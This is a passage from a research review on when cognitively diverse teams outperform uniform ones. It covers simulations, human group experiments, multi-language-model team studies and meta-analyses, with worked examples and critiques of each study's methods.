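Almirall and Tucci simulated 100 firms, each with 48 interdependent yes-or-no decisions. When a firm could no longer improve by changing one decision, it could turn to a shared catalogue of practices common among the leading firms. Firms did well when they compared how the practices would fit their own set-up, and worse when they all had to adopt the most widely supported practice. The catalogue's variety came from the variety among the firms. Reducing the firms' diversity to the lowest level in the model lowered the best result any firm found about 13 times as much as filling the catalogue from random firms instead of top performers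 did.

Learning from others also reduces that variety. Copying the best firm in view reduced the firms' diversity more than twice as much as choosing from the catalogue by fit. The firms differ in their current set-ups rather than in how their managers think, so the model supports the importance of judgement more directly than the hiring of people who think differently.

### How good the selection has to be

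Suppose each member of a team proposes an answer and someone then picks one. The picker's selection quality, s, is 0 for a random choice and 1 for always picking the best. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, use this measure to say when a mixed team beats a uniform one. Let M be the average quality of the mixed team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer, and B the quality of the uniform team, whose answers are all alike. The mixed team scores M + s(O − M), so it wins if

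s > (B − M) / (O − M)

In the puzzle example from the beginning, the three people solved 60, 50 and 40 puzzles alone, an average of 50, and 85 puzzles were solved by at least one of them. Three copies of the best person would solve 60. The threshold is therefore (60 − 50) / (85 − 50), or 0.29. The diverse group solved 75 in discussion, so its selection quality was 0.71, well above the threshold. If its members had tended to miss the same puzzles, so that only 65 were solved by at least one of them, the threshold would have been 0.67.

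The formula follows from the definition of s, so experiments can't refute it, but they can show whether real selection methods exceed the threshold. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this with teams of three language models, AI systems that generate text. They estimated a threshold of about 0.57 from a pilot with eight tasks. They then ran five set-ups on 42 tasks, from debugging and logic puzzles to poetry and medical ethics, and compared each result with a single answer from the model Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that the set-up's results and the single answers were equally good.

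| Team | How it chose its answer | Win rate, same judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models and a weaker one | Judges picked one | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Three different strong models | Judges picked one | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges picked one | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Three different strong models | Members voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Three different strong models | Another model blended the answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |

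Mixed teams beat the single model only when judges picked one answer. Blending the answers did worst, probably because a blend loses whatever made the best answer stand out. The judges were three other language models that both picked the answers and scored them, which biases the scores towards their choices. With two independent judges the advantage was much smaller, though the mixed teams with a judge still scored highest. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned the comparison that favoured including a weaker model, so that result needs to be replicated.

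The original judges also hardly agreed with one another about the three strong models' answers, scoring 0.095 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. One judge preferred the team's answer to the single model's 96% of the time, and another only 60%. Tasks such as poems and policy dilemmas may have no single scale from worse to better answers, in which case "selection quality" partly measures how well the selector's taste matches the scorer's.

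A team can also get above the threshold by choosing members who fail on different questions, which lowers it. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a way to measure this in advance. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly. If both are wrong on the same 20 questions, at least one is right on 80. If both are wrong on only 5, at least one is right on 95. The method combines each model's accuracy, how much the models' errors overlap, and how differently they spread their confidence over the possible answers. The last matters because wrong answers do less harm to a team when they are not all the same.

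The experiment used 11 models of similar size and seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Teams of three chosen at random answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, the three most accurate models 74.7%, and teams chosen by the combined measure 75.5%. Choosing by accuracy alone therefore achieved more than three quarters of the combined measure's gain over random teams. The team of the best individuals beat random teams, as Page would expect with such a small pool. The teams combined their members' answers using weights learned from earlier questions, so they relied on each model's past record and nobody had to recognise a right answer by looking at it. A company that makes one strategic choice every few years has no such record.

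## Experiments that make the same task harder

The 42 tasks that Maryanskyy and colleagues gave to language models ranged from debugging to poetry. If a mixed team beats a single model at debugging but not at poetry, the reason may be that debugging is harder for one model alone, that its answers are easier to check, or that its parts fit together in a way that suits a team. The comparison can't show which, because the two tasks differ in all these ways. The same problem affects any claim that groups do better on "hard" tasks if the hard and easy tasks are different tasks.

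Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two puzzles that were about equally hard to solve but not equally easy to check. To study difficulty, researchers instead need a single task that they can make harder without changing its rules, the kind of answer it requires or the way people check it. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) reported such an experiment in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. They define complexity as the number of parts a task has and the links between those parts. They argue that earlier measures were too unwieldy for comparing different kinds of task; one framework listed 27 separate factors.

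### Assigning students to rooms

In their task, people assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and people try to maximize the total value while meeting constraints, for example that two particular students may not share a room or live next door to each other. Moving a student to a better room can break a constraint that only a second move repairs, so the task has local peaks.

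In a simple version of the task, six students go into four rooms under two constraints, while in a complex one, 18 students go into eight rooms under 18 constraints. Ignoring the constraints, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to assign the students in the simple version and 8¹⁸, or about 18 quadrillion, in the complex one. Almaatouq and colleagues ranked the versions by how much computation an optimisation program needed to find the best assignment.

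This ranking doesn't separate the two sources of complexity, because the complex version has more students as well as more constraints. The NK model, by contrast, can add links between choices without adding choices. A group might do well on the complex version only because three people can move three students at once. "High complexity" is also relative. *Better together?*, a later study that used the same task, had a hard version with nine students, six rooms and eight constraints, but its participants rated their mental load at only about 5 out of 9.

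The 2021 experiment had two phases. In the first, 1,200 people each solved five versions of the task alone and took a test of how well they read emotions from people's eyes. In the second, 828 of them solved five new versions, from very low to very high complexity, with up to ten minutes for each. Almaatouq and colleagues sorted them by their first-phase results and assigned them at random to work alone or in groups of three, so that both conditions had a similar mix of people. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. Complete data came from 196 groups and 234 individuals.

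The groups were compared with nominal groups of three people who had worked alone. Each nominal group was represented by one member, who was either chosen at random or had scored highest, finished fastest or been most efficient in the first phase. Choosing by first-phase results imitates a manager who gives the job to the person with the best record. This standard is easier to beat than the best answer from any of the three, because that person doesn't always do best the next time.

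### Faster groups but not better answers

Almaatouq and colleagues measured quality (the score as a share of the highest possible score), time, and efficiency (score divided by time). Across groups and individuals, the average score fell from roughly 95% on the simplest version of the task to 85% on the most complex, and the average time rose from about two minutes to six. The table compares groups with the strongest individual on each measure.

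| Measure | Compared with | Simplest version | Most complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Highest scorer | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Speed | Fastest individual | Slower | As fast |
| Efficiency | Most efficient individual | Less efficient | More efficient |

On the most complex version, groups could be more efficient than any of the chosen individuals because they were as fast as the fastest individuals and scored higher than they did. A University of Pennsylvania summary describes the groups as matching their own fastest members, but the individuals in the comparison were other people, who worked alone.

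Complexity changed how groups ranked on speed and efficiency, but not on quality. Across the five levels, groups scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher than a randomly chosen individual. They scored about 0.08 lower than the individual with the best record, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Almaatouq and colleagues say a group shows weak synergy if it outperforms the average member of a nominal group, and strong synergy if it outperforms the best member. The groups showed strong synergy in efficiency on the most complex version, but only weak synergy in quality. Earlier research had also usually found only weak synergy.

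The strong result depends on measuring efficiency in points per minute of clock time. A group of three uses three people's time, so to match an individual in points per person-minute it would need to reach the same score in a third of the time. On the most complex version, the groups only equalled the fastest individuals' time, so one fast individual would easily have beaten them in points per person-minute. Comparing by clock time is fairer if nobody knows in advance who is fast and the manager has to set all three people to work anyway. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that the manager would then also need time to choose among the three answers, which the experiment left out.

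### Gains that grow and losses that don't

The program recorded every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups produced a first solution sooner than individuals at every level of complexity. But they spent longer than individuals trying other solutions after finding their best one, and they took longer to submit their final solution. These delays are process losses, and they were about the same size at every level. Almaatouq and colleagues suspect that members wanted everyone's agreement before they stopped.

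Groups and individuals spent most of their time getting from their first solution to their best one. Groups took longer to do this than the fastest individuals on the simplest version of the task, but less time on the most complex version. For example, if a group always needs an extra minute to finish, it can't save enough time to beat an individual who finds her best solution in one minute. But if she needs five minutes and the group needs three plus the extra minute, the group finishes a minute ahead of her.

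Almaatouq and colleagues think this may explain why researchers have reported process losses more often than gains, since most laboratory tasks are very simple. Easy tasks also leave little room for better answers. But the experiment doesn't show why groups found their best solutions faster on complex versions. The groups may have divided the students among themselves, taken turns to think and act, or been more willing to accept a good-enough solution.

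It is harder to explain why the groups' best solutions were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals (p = 0.27), even though groups tried more solutions, tried them faster and searched more widely. Groups also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Software that saves the best solution so far could prevent this. Skilled individuals may do as well with less searching because they can picture the problem well enough to reject bad moves without trying them.

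The experiment compares groups with individuals, not diverse groups with homogeneous ones, so none of these results concern cognitive diversity. Even three people who think alike can save time by each moving a few of the students.

### Which groups did best

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, examined four features of the same 196 groups to find out what distinguished the better ones. The table gives the change in a group's score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in each feature.

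| Feature of the group | Measure | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill | First-phase scores on two moderately complex versions | +0.40 |
| Diversity of skill | How much those scores differed within the group | +0.16 |
| Social perceptiveness | Score on the test of reading emotions | +0.13 |
| Diversity of cognitive style | Whether members approached the task differently | Not significant |

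None of the four had a detectable effect on time or efficiency. The changes in score are averages over the five levels of complexity, so they don't show whether diversity helps more as a task gets harder.

Almaatouq and colleagues measured cognitive style by asking people how they approached the task. "Optimizers" first gave every student the room that student valued most, then sorted out the conflicts. "Resolvers" first placed the students with conflicts, then moved students to better rooms. A group counted as diverse if it contained both types. The measure was sound, since people tended to give the same answer when asked again (a correlation of 0.74) and their answers matched what they did during the task.

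But the two styles may not be different enough to help a group. Both types make the same moves and differ mainly in the order of their work. In Hong and Page's simulation, agents that used the same jumps in a different order got stuck at the same points, and something similar may have happened here. A group also can't have more than two styles, however varied its members are in other ways.

Diversity of skill was associated with higher scores, but it measures differences in ability, not in thinking. A group whose members scored 70, 80 and 90 has the same average as a group whose members all scored 80, but its best member is stronger, and that member may account for the gain. The effects of average skill and diversity of skill are also hard to separate because scores have an upper limit, so a group whose average is close to the maximum can't have members who differ much.

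For someone choosing a group, it matters more how well each feature predicts the results of new groups. Almaatouq and colleagues tested this by fitting models to some groups and predicting the scores of others. A short list of features from earlier research explained about 24% of the variation in scores. With 19 features, the best of 100 statistical models explained 45%. The researchers then shuffled one feature at a time among the groups to see how much worse the predictions became. By this test, average skill was about five times as important as diversity of skill and nearly 12 times as important as social perceptiveness.

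Almaatouq and colleagues see a conflict between these findings and claims based on Hong and Page's model, though they stress that other tasks and other kinds of diversity might give different results. Two features of the experiment make the conflict smaller than it seems. People's earlier scores predicted how well their groups did later, so ability carried over from one version of the task to the next, as it does on Grim and colleagues' smoother rings but not on Hong and Page's random one. The groups had only three members, and Grim and colleagues found that small groups gained most from having the best agents.

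Groups that sent more messages scored no higher and took longer, while groups whose members alternated their moves more often finished sooner. Almaatouq and colleagues did not control how much the groups talked or took turns, so a group may have sent more messages because it was already struggling.

### Passing a solution on or working separately

How a group should divide its work can also depend on the task's complexity. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains as Methods for Collective Problem-Solving* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compares two arrangements. In a chain, each person starts from the solution the previous person left, as in Grim and colleagues' relay. Independent solvers form a nominal group: they all start from the same solution and work separately, and the best result is kept.

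The problems were NK landscapes with ten choices, either smooth (K = 1) or rugged (K = 8). Each participant could change only three or only six of the ten choices. Yahosseini and Moussaïd treat this number as one aspect of skill, because changing more choices lets a person reach more solutions. They simulated groups of eight, then ran the experiment with people.

Chains outperformed independent solvers on the smooth landscapes. Their lead was about two and a half times as large when participants could change three choices as when they could change six. On the rugged landscapes, independent solvers did better, by similar margins in both cases.

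A simplified example with K = 0 shows why chains do well on smooth problems. Suppose a group of eight starts from a solution with five of the ten choices right, and each member can change three choices picked at random. An independent solver corrects whichever of her three choices are wrong. The best of the eight will end with 7.5 choices right on average, because nobody can correct more than three. In a chain, each member adds corrections to those already made. Together, the eight can change 9.4 of the ten choices on average, so the chain ends with about 9.7 right.

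On a rugged landscape, independent solvers can keep the highest of several peaks, as the agents in Grim and colleagues' tournament could. Chains did worse on these landscapes than the first simulation had predicted, because people sometimes abandoned a good solution. In 11% of the cases where a participant tried something worse, they did not immediately return to the better solution. A chain's result is its last member's solution, so one such decision near the end can undo the progress made before it. Adding people to a chain could therefore lower its score. Independent solvers lose much less when one person abandons a good solution, because somebody else's result may still be good.

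Yahosseini and Moussaïd also measured each group's diversity by counting the choices that only one member of a pair could change and averaging across pairs. If one person can change choices 1, 2 and 3 and another can change 3, 4 and 5, that pair's count is four. More diverse groups did better both as independent solvers and as chains, but diversity accounted for about 10% of the variation in performance among groups of independent solvers and only 1% among chains.

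This is one of the few human experiments in which group members could make different moves, as the two bakers can. But part of the effect may come from skill, because the more skilled groups are also more diverse on this measure if participants received their choices at random. Two people who can each change three choices will then differ on 4.2 choices on average, and two who can each change six will differ on 4.8. The analysis appears to pool both skill levels, and in the simulations extra skill helped independent solvers more than it helped chains, the same pattern Yahosseini and Moussaïd report for diversity. Comparing groups at the same skill level would show how much diversity adds by itself.

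### Searching a hidden surface

Experiments on who should see whose solutions have given conflicting results, and one reason may be that their tasks differed in difficulty. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports simulations of solvers looking for the shortest tour of a set of cities, a problem that gets harder with each added city. The solvers were linked either in a line or all to one another. The choice of network most affected the chance of finding the best tour at intermediate numbers of cities. When there are few cities, solvers find the best tour whatever their links, and when there are very many, a good tour reveals so little about the best one that sharing it doesn't help. An experiment that finds no effect of the network may therefore have used a problem that was too easy or too hard.

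In the best-known experiment with people, published in 2012, Mason and Watts tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction that sparse networks do better on complex problems. Groups of 16 people searched a surface they couldn't see. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a point, received the height of the surface there as a payoff, and saw the points and payoffs of three others. The eight networks differed in the average number of steps information had to travel between two people, from 2.2 in the most efficient network to 3.9 in the least efficient.

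Groups in networks with shorter paths earned more, even on complex surfaces, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, summarise Mason and Watts's explanation that people copied one another only partly and inexactly, and so kept enough variety for fast communication to do more good than harm. He, Kuhlman and Deng also re-analysed 232 of the original games. Each extra step in average path length was associated with an average payoff 4.65 points lower. This was significant when they analysed each game separately (p = 0.010) but not when they averaged the games for each network (p = 0.082), because there were only eight networks.

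He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They built 60 surfaces at three levels of complexity, all with a highest point worth 100. The simplest surfaces had no extra seeded peaks and the most complex had eight. As complexity increased, the share of points worth 80 or more fell from about 20% to 10% and then 5%.

In 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, the copies picked the exact centre of the map, so the whole group learned the height of only one point. He and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions telling each agent to pick its first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100 and helped at all three levels of complexity. The choice among the eight networks made a difference of less than three points.

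The agents were identical in both cases, so the added sentence gave the group only transient diversity. The shares of high points show how much sixteen different starts can help:

| Complexity | Points worth 80 or more | One shared random start finds one | At least one of 16 random starts finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 97% |
| Moderate | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| High | 5% | 5% | 56% |

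Sixteen starts are most likely to succeed on the simplest surface, where their chance is about five times that of a single start. On the most complex surface their chance is lower, but it is about eleven times that of a single start.

When agents started at random positions, shorter network paths helped the language models, as they had helped people. When every agent started at the centre, path length made no significant difference. Making the surface more complex didn't change the effect of path length for any type of agent, so the repeated experiment doesn't support the prediction that sparse networks do better on complex problems.

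The language models also lost variety faster than people did. By the last round, two agents' choices were on average two to three points apart on the map, while two people's were ten points apart. From the second round on, the models picked a point close to a neighbour's previous choice 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. People who copied more also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but this link was weak among the models with the original instructions (0.25). He and colleagues conclude that the models often copied a location regardless of its payoff. They tested one model with one form of instructions, so other models may search differently.

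### Language-model teams with personas

Researchers can also vary a group of language models by giving each one a persona, a description of the person it should play. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave each agent a gender, age, ethnicity and type of occupation. They tested four small models, with seven to eight billion parameters, on questions about common sense, multi-step reasoning, social situations and hate speech. In flat teams, the agents answered, read one another's answers for two to four rounds and voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and made the final decision.

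Teams with personas were less accurate on average than teams without them, by 1.35 percentage points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones. In flat teams of three, personas lowered accuracy on common sense, multi-step reasoning and social situations but raised it on hate speech. In hierarchical teams, they lowered it on hate speech and raised it on social situations. Muralidharan and colleagues label all these differences significant, but some of the test statistics they report, such as a t of −0.25, are far too small to be significant.

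This is weak evidence against cognitive diversity. The personas are demographic labels, and an agent told to be a retired electrician knows no more about wiring than teammates running on the same model. The comparison also confounds role-playing with variety, because the teams without personas have neither. A small model may answer worse in any role, even if all its teammates play the same one. Consistent with this, accuracy on the common-sense questions rose slightly among flat teams with personas as the personas became more varied. A fairer test would compare teams with mixed personas to teams whose members all had the same persona.

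The four sets of questions also differ in subject, format and difficulty, so the results can't show why personas helped on one set and hurt on another.

### Placing many tasks on one map

Varying a single task solves this problem, but the findings may not apply to other tasks. Almaatouq and colleagues can say how complexity affects groups assigning students to rooms, but not whether it has the same effect on groups writing a report or diagnosing a fault. They therefore called for a theory of group tasks based on experiments with many types of task.

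*The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, addresses this problem by describing many tasks on a common set of dimensions, so researchers can tell how similar two tasks are. It uses these descriptions to predict how much of an advantage groups will have. If researchers know how groups did on similar tasks, they can estimate how groups will do on a task that nobody has tested.

Such a map lets researchers compare tasks on more than difficulty. But two tasks close together on it may still differ in ways its dimensions omit, and a dimension that predicts group advantage need not cause it. Making one task harder remains the better way to test a cause, and researchers can then use the map to choose other tasks on which to repeat the test. Predicting when diverse groups will do better than homogeneous ones would also require results for both kinds of group on each task, because a group's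 advantage over individuals may come entirely from dividing the work.

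## Prescribed steps and demands for innovation

People who assigned students to rooms could start with the students' wishes or with the conflicts between them, at every level of difficulty. They would not have that choice on a regimented task, where someone else has prescribed the steps and doing well means carrying them out. An innovative task requires a new and useful result, so following an existing procedure is not enough to complete it.

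Whether a task has prescribed steps or demands innovation is separate from how difficult it is. A long surgical checklist is regimented but still hard, since a tired team can easily skip an item or answer it wrongly. Naming a new biscuit calls for something new, yet anyone can suggest a name in a minute. Many tasks are neither regimented nor innovative, because people can choose their method but don't have to produce anything new.

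| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Packing a standard order | Completing a long surgical checklist |
| Free choice of method, nothing new needed | Loading a car | Assigning 18 students to eight rooms |
| Something new needed | Naming a biscuit | Finding a drug for an untreatable disease |

### What a procedure leaves out

The two bakers show why Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect little from diversity on a regimented task. Without a recipe, the bakers make different loaves because their heuristics differ. If a bakery gives them both a recipe with exact weights and times, their loaves should be the same, because neither baker can use their own heuristics. A good recipe also hides differences in ability, because a baker who could never have discovered the best loaf can now make it.

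This argument implies only that diversity won't help. Wallrich and colleagues made a stronger prediction, that diversity has a more negative link with performance when a team produces a set output by a set method. That prediction also requires diversity to have a drawback, such as misunderstandings between people who think differently. The team would still have this drawback on a regimented task, with no benefit to make up for it.

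Procedures cover only what their designers foresaw. A surgical team may complete every item on its checklist and still have to notice that a pump is making an unfamiliar noise. Carrying out the steps is a conjunctive task, since one mistake can spoil the result, while noticing an irregularity is disjunctive, since one person can do it for the group if the others listen.

Diversity can make a team worse at carrying out prescribed steps but better at noticing irregularities, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team of three similar people carries out the steps correctly in 95% of operations, and a mixed team of three, which has more misunderstandings, in 90%. Each person has a 50% chance of noticing an irregularity. The similar people all miss the same ones, so their team notices half of them. The members of the mixed team notice irregularities independently of one another, so their team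 notices 87.5%. An operation succeeds if the team carries out the steps correctly and notices any irregularity that occurs.

| Share of operations with an irregularity | Similar team succeeds | Mixed team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| 1 in 4 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The two teams perform equally well when about one operation in seven has an irregularity. So even on a regimented task, the value of diversity depends on how often something happens that the procedure doesn't cover.

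Aggarwal's dissertation, *Cognitive Style Diversity in Teams*, studied tasks on which errors are costly. Cognitive styles are consistent differences in how people take in and process information. Verbalizers rely mainly on words. Object visualizers think of a building as a clear picture, while spatial visualizers are more likely to imagine its blueprint. Scientists tend to score higher on spatial visualization and artists on object visualization. A mixture of these styles is therefore close to what this report means by cognitive diversity.

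In a laboratory study of 64 teams working on a building task, teams with more varied cognitive styles were less likely to agree on a strategy, and teams that agreed less made more errors. In another study, 70 pairs worked on a task that required navigating and identifying things. Pairs high in spatial visualization paid more attention to the details of the process than pairs high in object visualization, and pairs that paid more attention to these details made fewer errors. So when team members share a style, it also matters which style they share.

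These tasks had a set goal, but the teams still had to agree on how to reach it. A checklist that prescribes every step removes that need, so mixed teams should lose less from disagreement when they have one. The harm Aggarwal found is probably greatest when the output is fixed but the method is not. The study also counted the errors teams made but not the unforeseen problems they caught, so it tests only the side of the example where similar teams have the advantage.

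Aggarwal also looked for a way to have several styles in a team without the disagreements. Teams did better on execution tasks when more of their members were versatile, meaning strong in more than one style, partly because these teams learned more about the process between attempts. Performance generally rose with team size and then fell, but it kept rising in teams with versatile members. A versatile member can probably explain the blueprint to a colleague who thinks in pictures, though people who are strong in two styles may simply be more able.

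### Complexity and innovation in 146 studies

Two early meta-analyses disagreed about whether diversity helps more on difficult tasks. A 2000 analysis of 13 studies found that it does, but a 2007 analysis of 35 studies could not confirm this. Van Dijk and colleagues expected task complexity to matter for job-related diversity but not for demographic diversity, because complex work usually requires knowledge that people get from education, training and experience on the job.

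Their meta-analysis, also a chapter of van Dijk's thesis, *Diversity, Status, and Performance* (2013), combined 612 effect sizes from 146 studies. The median study had 59 teams, with an average of about five members. Job-related diversity, meaning differences in function, educational background or length of service, had an average correlation with performance of 0.05. The average for demographic diversity was −0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. For deep-level diversity, which covered personality, values, attitudes, abilities and cognitive differences, it was −0.01.

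The table shows how the correlations changed with the task. Van Dijk and colleagues counted a task as highly complex if people had to work on different things at once, as when a team develops a high-tech product. They counted it as simple if it required little mental effort, as on an assembly line. "Required work" means how well teams did their assigned job, and "innovation" covers creativity and outcomes such as the number of ideas. An asterisk marks correlations that differ significantly from zero.

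| | Job-related diversity | Demographic diversity | Deep-level diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Moderately complex tasks | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highly complex tasks | 0.06* | 0.01 | −0.18* |
| Required work | 0.04* | −0.02* | −0.01 |
| Innovation | 0.09* | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first column agrees with the standard claim, since job-related diversity went with better performance on complex tasks and with more innovation. Complexity made a significant difference. The difference between innovation and required work was significant when all kinds of diversity were combined, but not for job-related diversity alone, where the test statistic was 2.61 and the threshold was 3.84. The abstract's statement that job-related diversity is more positively related to innovation is therefore less certain than it sounds.

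The largest correlation in the table goes against the standard claim, as teams whose members differed more in personality, values or thinking did worse on highly complex tasks. It comes from only eight studies of 383 teams, and it mixes differences in people's methods with differences in what they want. But the studies that came closest to measuring cognitive diversity don't show a benefit either. Eleven of them, across all kinds of task, had an average correlation of −0.06, not significantly different from zero. The evidence for diversity thus comes mainly from job functions and job histories, which indicate what people know but not how they search.

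The correlations also depended on how performance was measured. When leaders from outside the team rated it, performance had a correlation of 0.09 with job-related diversity and −0.06 with demographic diversity. With objective measures, such as financial results or the number of correct answers, neither correlation was significantly different from zero. Van Dijk and colleagues think that outside leaders favoured mixtures of professions and underrated teams with more women or ethnic minorities. Such bias doesn't explain the results for complex tasks and innovation, because in the studies with objective measures the correlation for job-related diversity was 0.07 on highly complex tasks (19 studies) and 0.14 for innovation (five studies).

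### A larger analysis with its plan fixed in advance

Wallrich and colleagues had more than four times as many effect sizes and searched in 13 languages. Theirs was a registered report, so a journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before they collected the data, and they could not then choose whichever comparison supported a story. They also decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter.

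The average correlation with performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.014 for demographic diversity. The cognitive category is broad and also mostly an indirect measure of how people think, since 32% of its effect sizes came from differences in members' education level and another 28% from differences in their degrees.

Complexity still made a difference, but less clearly. Cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more positively with performance on highly complex tasks than on simple ones, though the average correlations stayed below 0.1 even on complex tasks. When Wallrich and colleagues accounted for the other features they had planned to test, only the result for cognitive diversity remained, and it was marginally significant. Complexity explained almost none of the variation between effect sizes.

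Wallrich and colleagues classified tasks' complexity by how much education or professional expertise they require, because an established scale of task complexity was too ambiguous for coders to apply consistently. By this measure, professional sports teams do highly complex work. But a task can demand years of training and still be smooth, with few local peaks, so the analysis doesn't test whether diversity helps more on rugged problems.

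The evidence for innovation was stronger. The average correlation was 0.056 for outcomes related to creativity and innovation and 0.020 for others. It was 0.058 for research and development teams and also 0.020 for other teams. Both differences were significant, but Wallrich and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the correlations are again too small to meet their own standard.

They could hardly test the claim about prescribed steps. Only 90 of their 646 samples described what counted as success clearly enough to classify it, and few of these involved producing a set output. Among the 90, production and creative tasks did not differ significantly, but with so few relevant studies, this is weak evidence either way. It is plausible that regimented work leaves no room for diversity to help, but there is much less evidence for this than for the idea that diversity matters more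 when a task demands innovation.

### What a correlation of 0.05 means

If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines the chance that a team with above-average diversity also performs better than average. That chance is 50% when the correlation is zero.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | All teams | 50.8% |
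| 0.056 | Creativity and innovation | 51.8% |
| 0.10 | Smallest that Wallrich and colleagues consider meaningful | 53.2% |

On average, a manager who chose the more diverse of two otherwise similar research teams would hardly notice the difference, but the effect varies widely between situations. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, which corresponds to a chance of about 45% to 57% that the more diverse team performs better. Some teams may therefore gain noticeably from diversity while others lose, and the features tested in these analyses explain little of this variation.

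Some of the measures also make real effects hard to see. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and researchers often judged them by the whole company's financial results, which depend on much more than how the managers solve problems. The way researchers calculate diversity is another difficulty. If one team's members have been with the company for 1, 1, 21 and 21 years, and another's for 1, 8, 14 and 21 years, the first team has a larger standard deviation (10 against 7.4). A common measure therefore treats the first team as more diverse, although it has only two kinds of experience and the other has four.

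The correlations can't show that diversity caused the differences in performance. In most of the studies, researchers measured diversity and performance at about the same time. A laboratory that wins a large grant can afford to hire from more disciplines, so its success may come before its diversity. A well-run company may both recruit widely and perform well, even if neither affects the other. Measuring performance a year later avoids only part of this problem.

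Comparisons between tasks also cannot show that complexity or innovation made diversity more useful. Teams that do highly complex work differ from assembly-line teams in education, pay and how closely managers supervise them, and any of these might explain why diversity correlates more positively with performance in the complex work. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to mixed and uniform teams, then give both kinds of team two versions of the same task, one with prescribed steps and one without.

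Wallrich and colleagues mention an experiment in which teams of students started real companies, and teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better regardless of their average ability. But experiments were rare in their data, and most were done in rather artificial laboratory settings. They add that the lack of a substantial correlation is still informative, because a strong causal effect should normally produce one.

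That is true if more diversity keeps having the same effect. If moderate diversity is best, a strong effect can produce no correlation. For example, if teams with low, medium and high diversity score 70, 80 and 70, the correlation between diversity and score is zero. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports in the analysis tested for a nonlinear relationship. Researchers most often predicted that performance would rise and then fall. Most claimed support for their predictions, but only one report properly tested for a turning point. The others could not show whether performance falls after a certain point or just stops rising.

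### Thinking styles and creative projects

Aggarwal and Woolley (2019), in *Team Creativity, Cognition, and Cognitive Style Diversity*, followed 112 project teams of MBA students over time. They found that differences in cognitive style both helped and hindered how teams organised their knowledge, which in turn influenced how creative the teams were.

Differences within a team make it easier to see who is good at what. If one member draws, another writes and a third works out dimensions, their teammates soon notice and send each part of the work to the right person, whereas nobody stands out when everyone sketches equally well. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what a transactive memory system. Aggarwal and Woolley describe the differences as signals that help a team find its own expertise.

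The negative side is probably agreement about strategy, which Aggarwal's building teams also found harder when their styles varied. The dissertation includes a study of 112 graduate-student teams, apparently the same ones, that separates three aspects of creativity:

- Fluency is how many ideas a team has.
- Flexibility is how many different kinds of ideas it has.
- Originality is how unusual its ideas are.

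Teams with a better transactive memory had more ideas and more kinds of ideas. Originality depended instead on how much the team agreed about its strategy and on what that strategy focused on. Teams with more varied styles did better on all three measures, so the benefits of diversity outweighed its drawbacks on these projects, but not on the building task. This is the clearest evidence so far that the same kind of diversity can help with creative work and hurt careful execution, although the two studies used different tasks and different teams.

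More variety in cognitive style is not always better, however. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (2019) measured the collective intelligence of 98 teams, meaning their general ability to do well on many kinds of task. It was highest in teams with moderately varied styles and lower in teams with very similar or very different ones. Too much variety probably makes it hard for members to understand one another, while too little leaves them with little to add.

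The same teams played ten rounds of a game in which each player chooses a level of effort without consulting the others. The lowest choice limits what everyone can earn, so high effort is wasted unless everyone chooses it. Teams with higher collective intelligence learned faster. The game is conjunctive and leaves no room for new ideas, so good results depend on predicting what teammates will do. The study suggests that moderate diversity can accompany better coordination, not just more ideas. But collective intelligence covers many kinds of task, so this measure can't show whether the best level of diversity is higher for innovation than for routine work.

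### Fewer ideas when people talk

Brainstorming shows that creative work does not always call for a group. People in a brainstorming session say whatever ideas come to mind and put off criticism until later. They usually produce fewer different ideas than a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone with their ideas pooled. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) traced much of this process loss to the need to take turns speaking. While people wait, they forget ideas, decide not to mention them, or listen instead of thinking of more. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) confirmed that brainstorming groups lose productivity.

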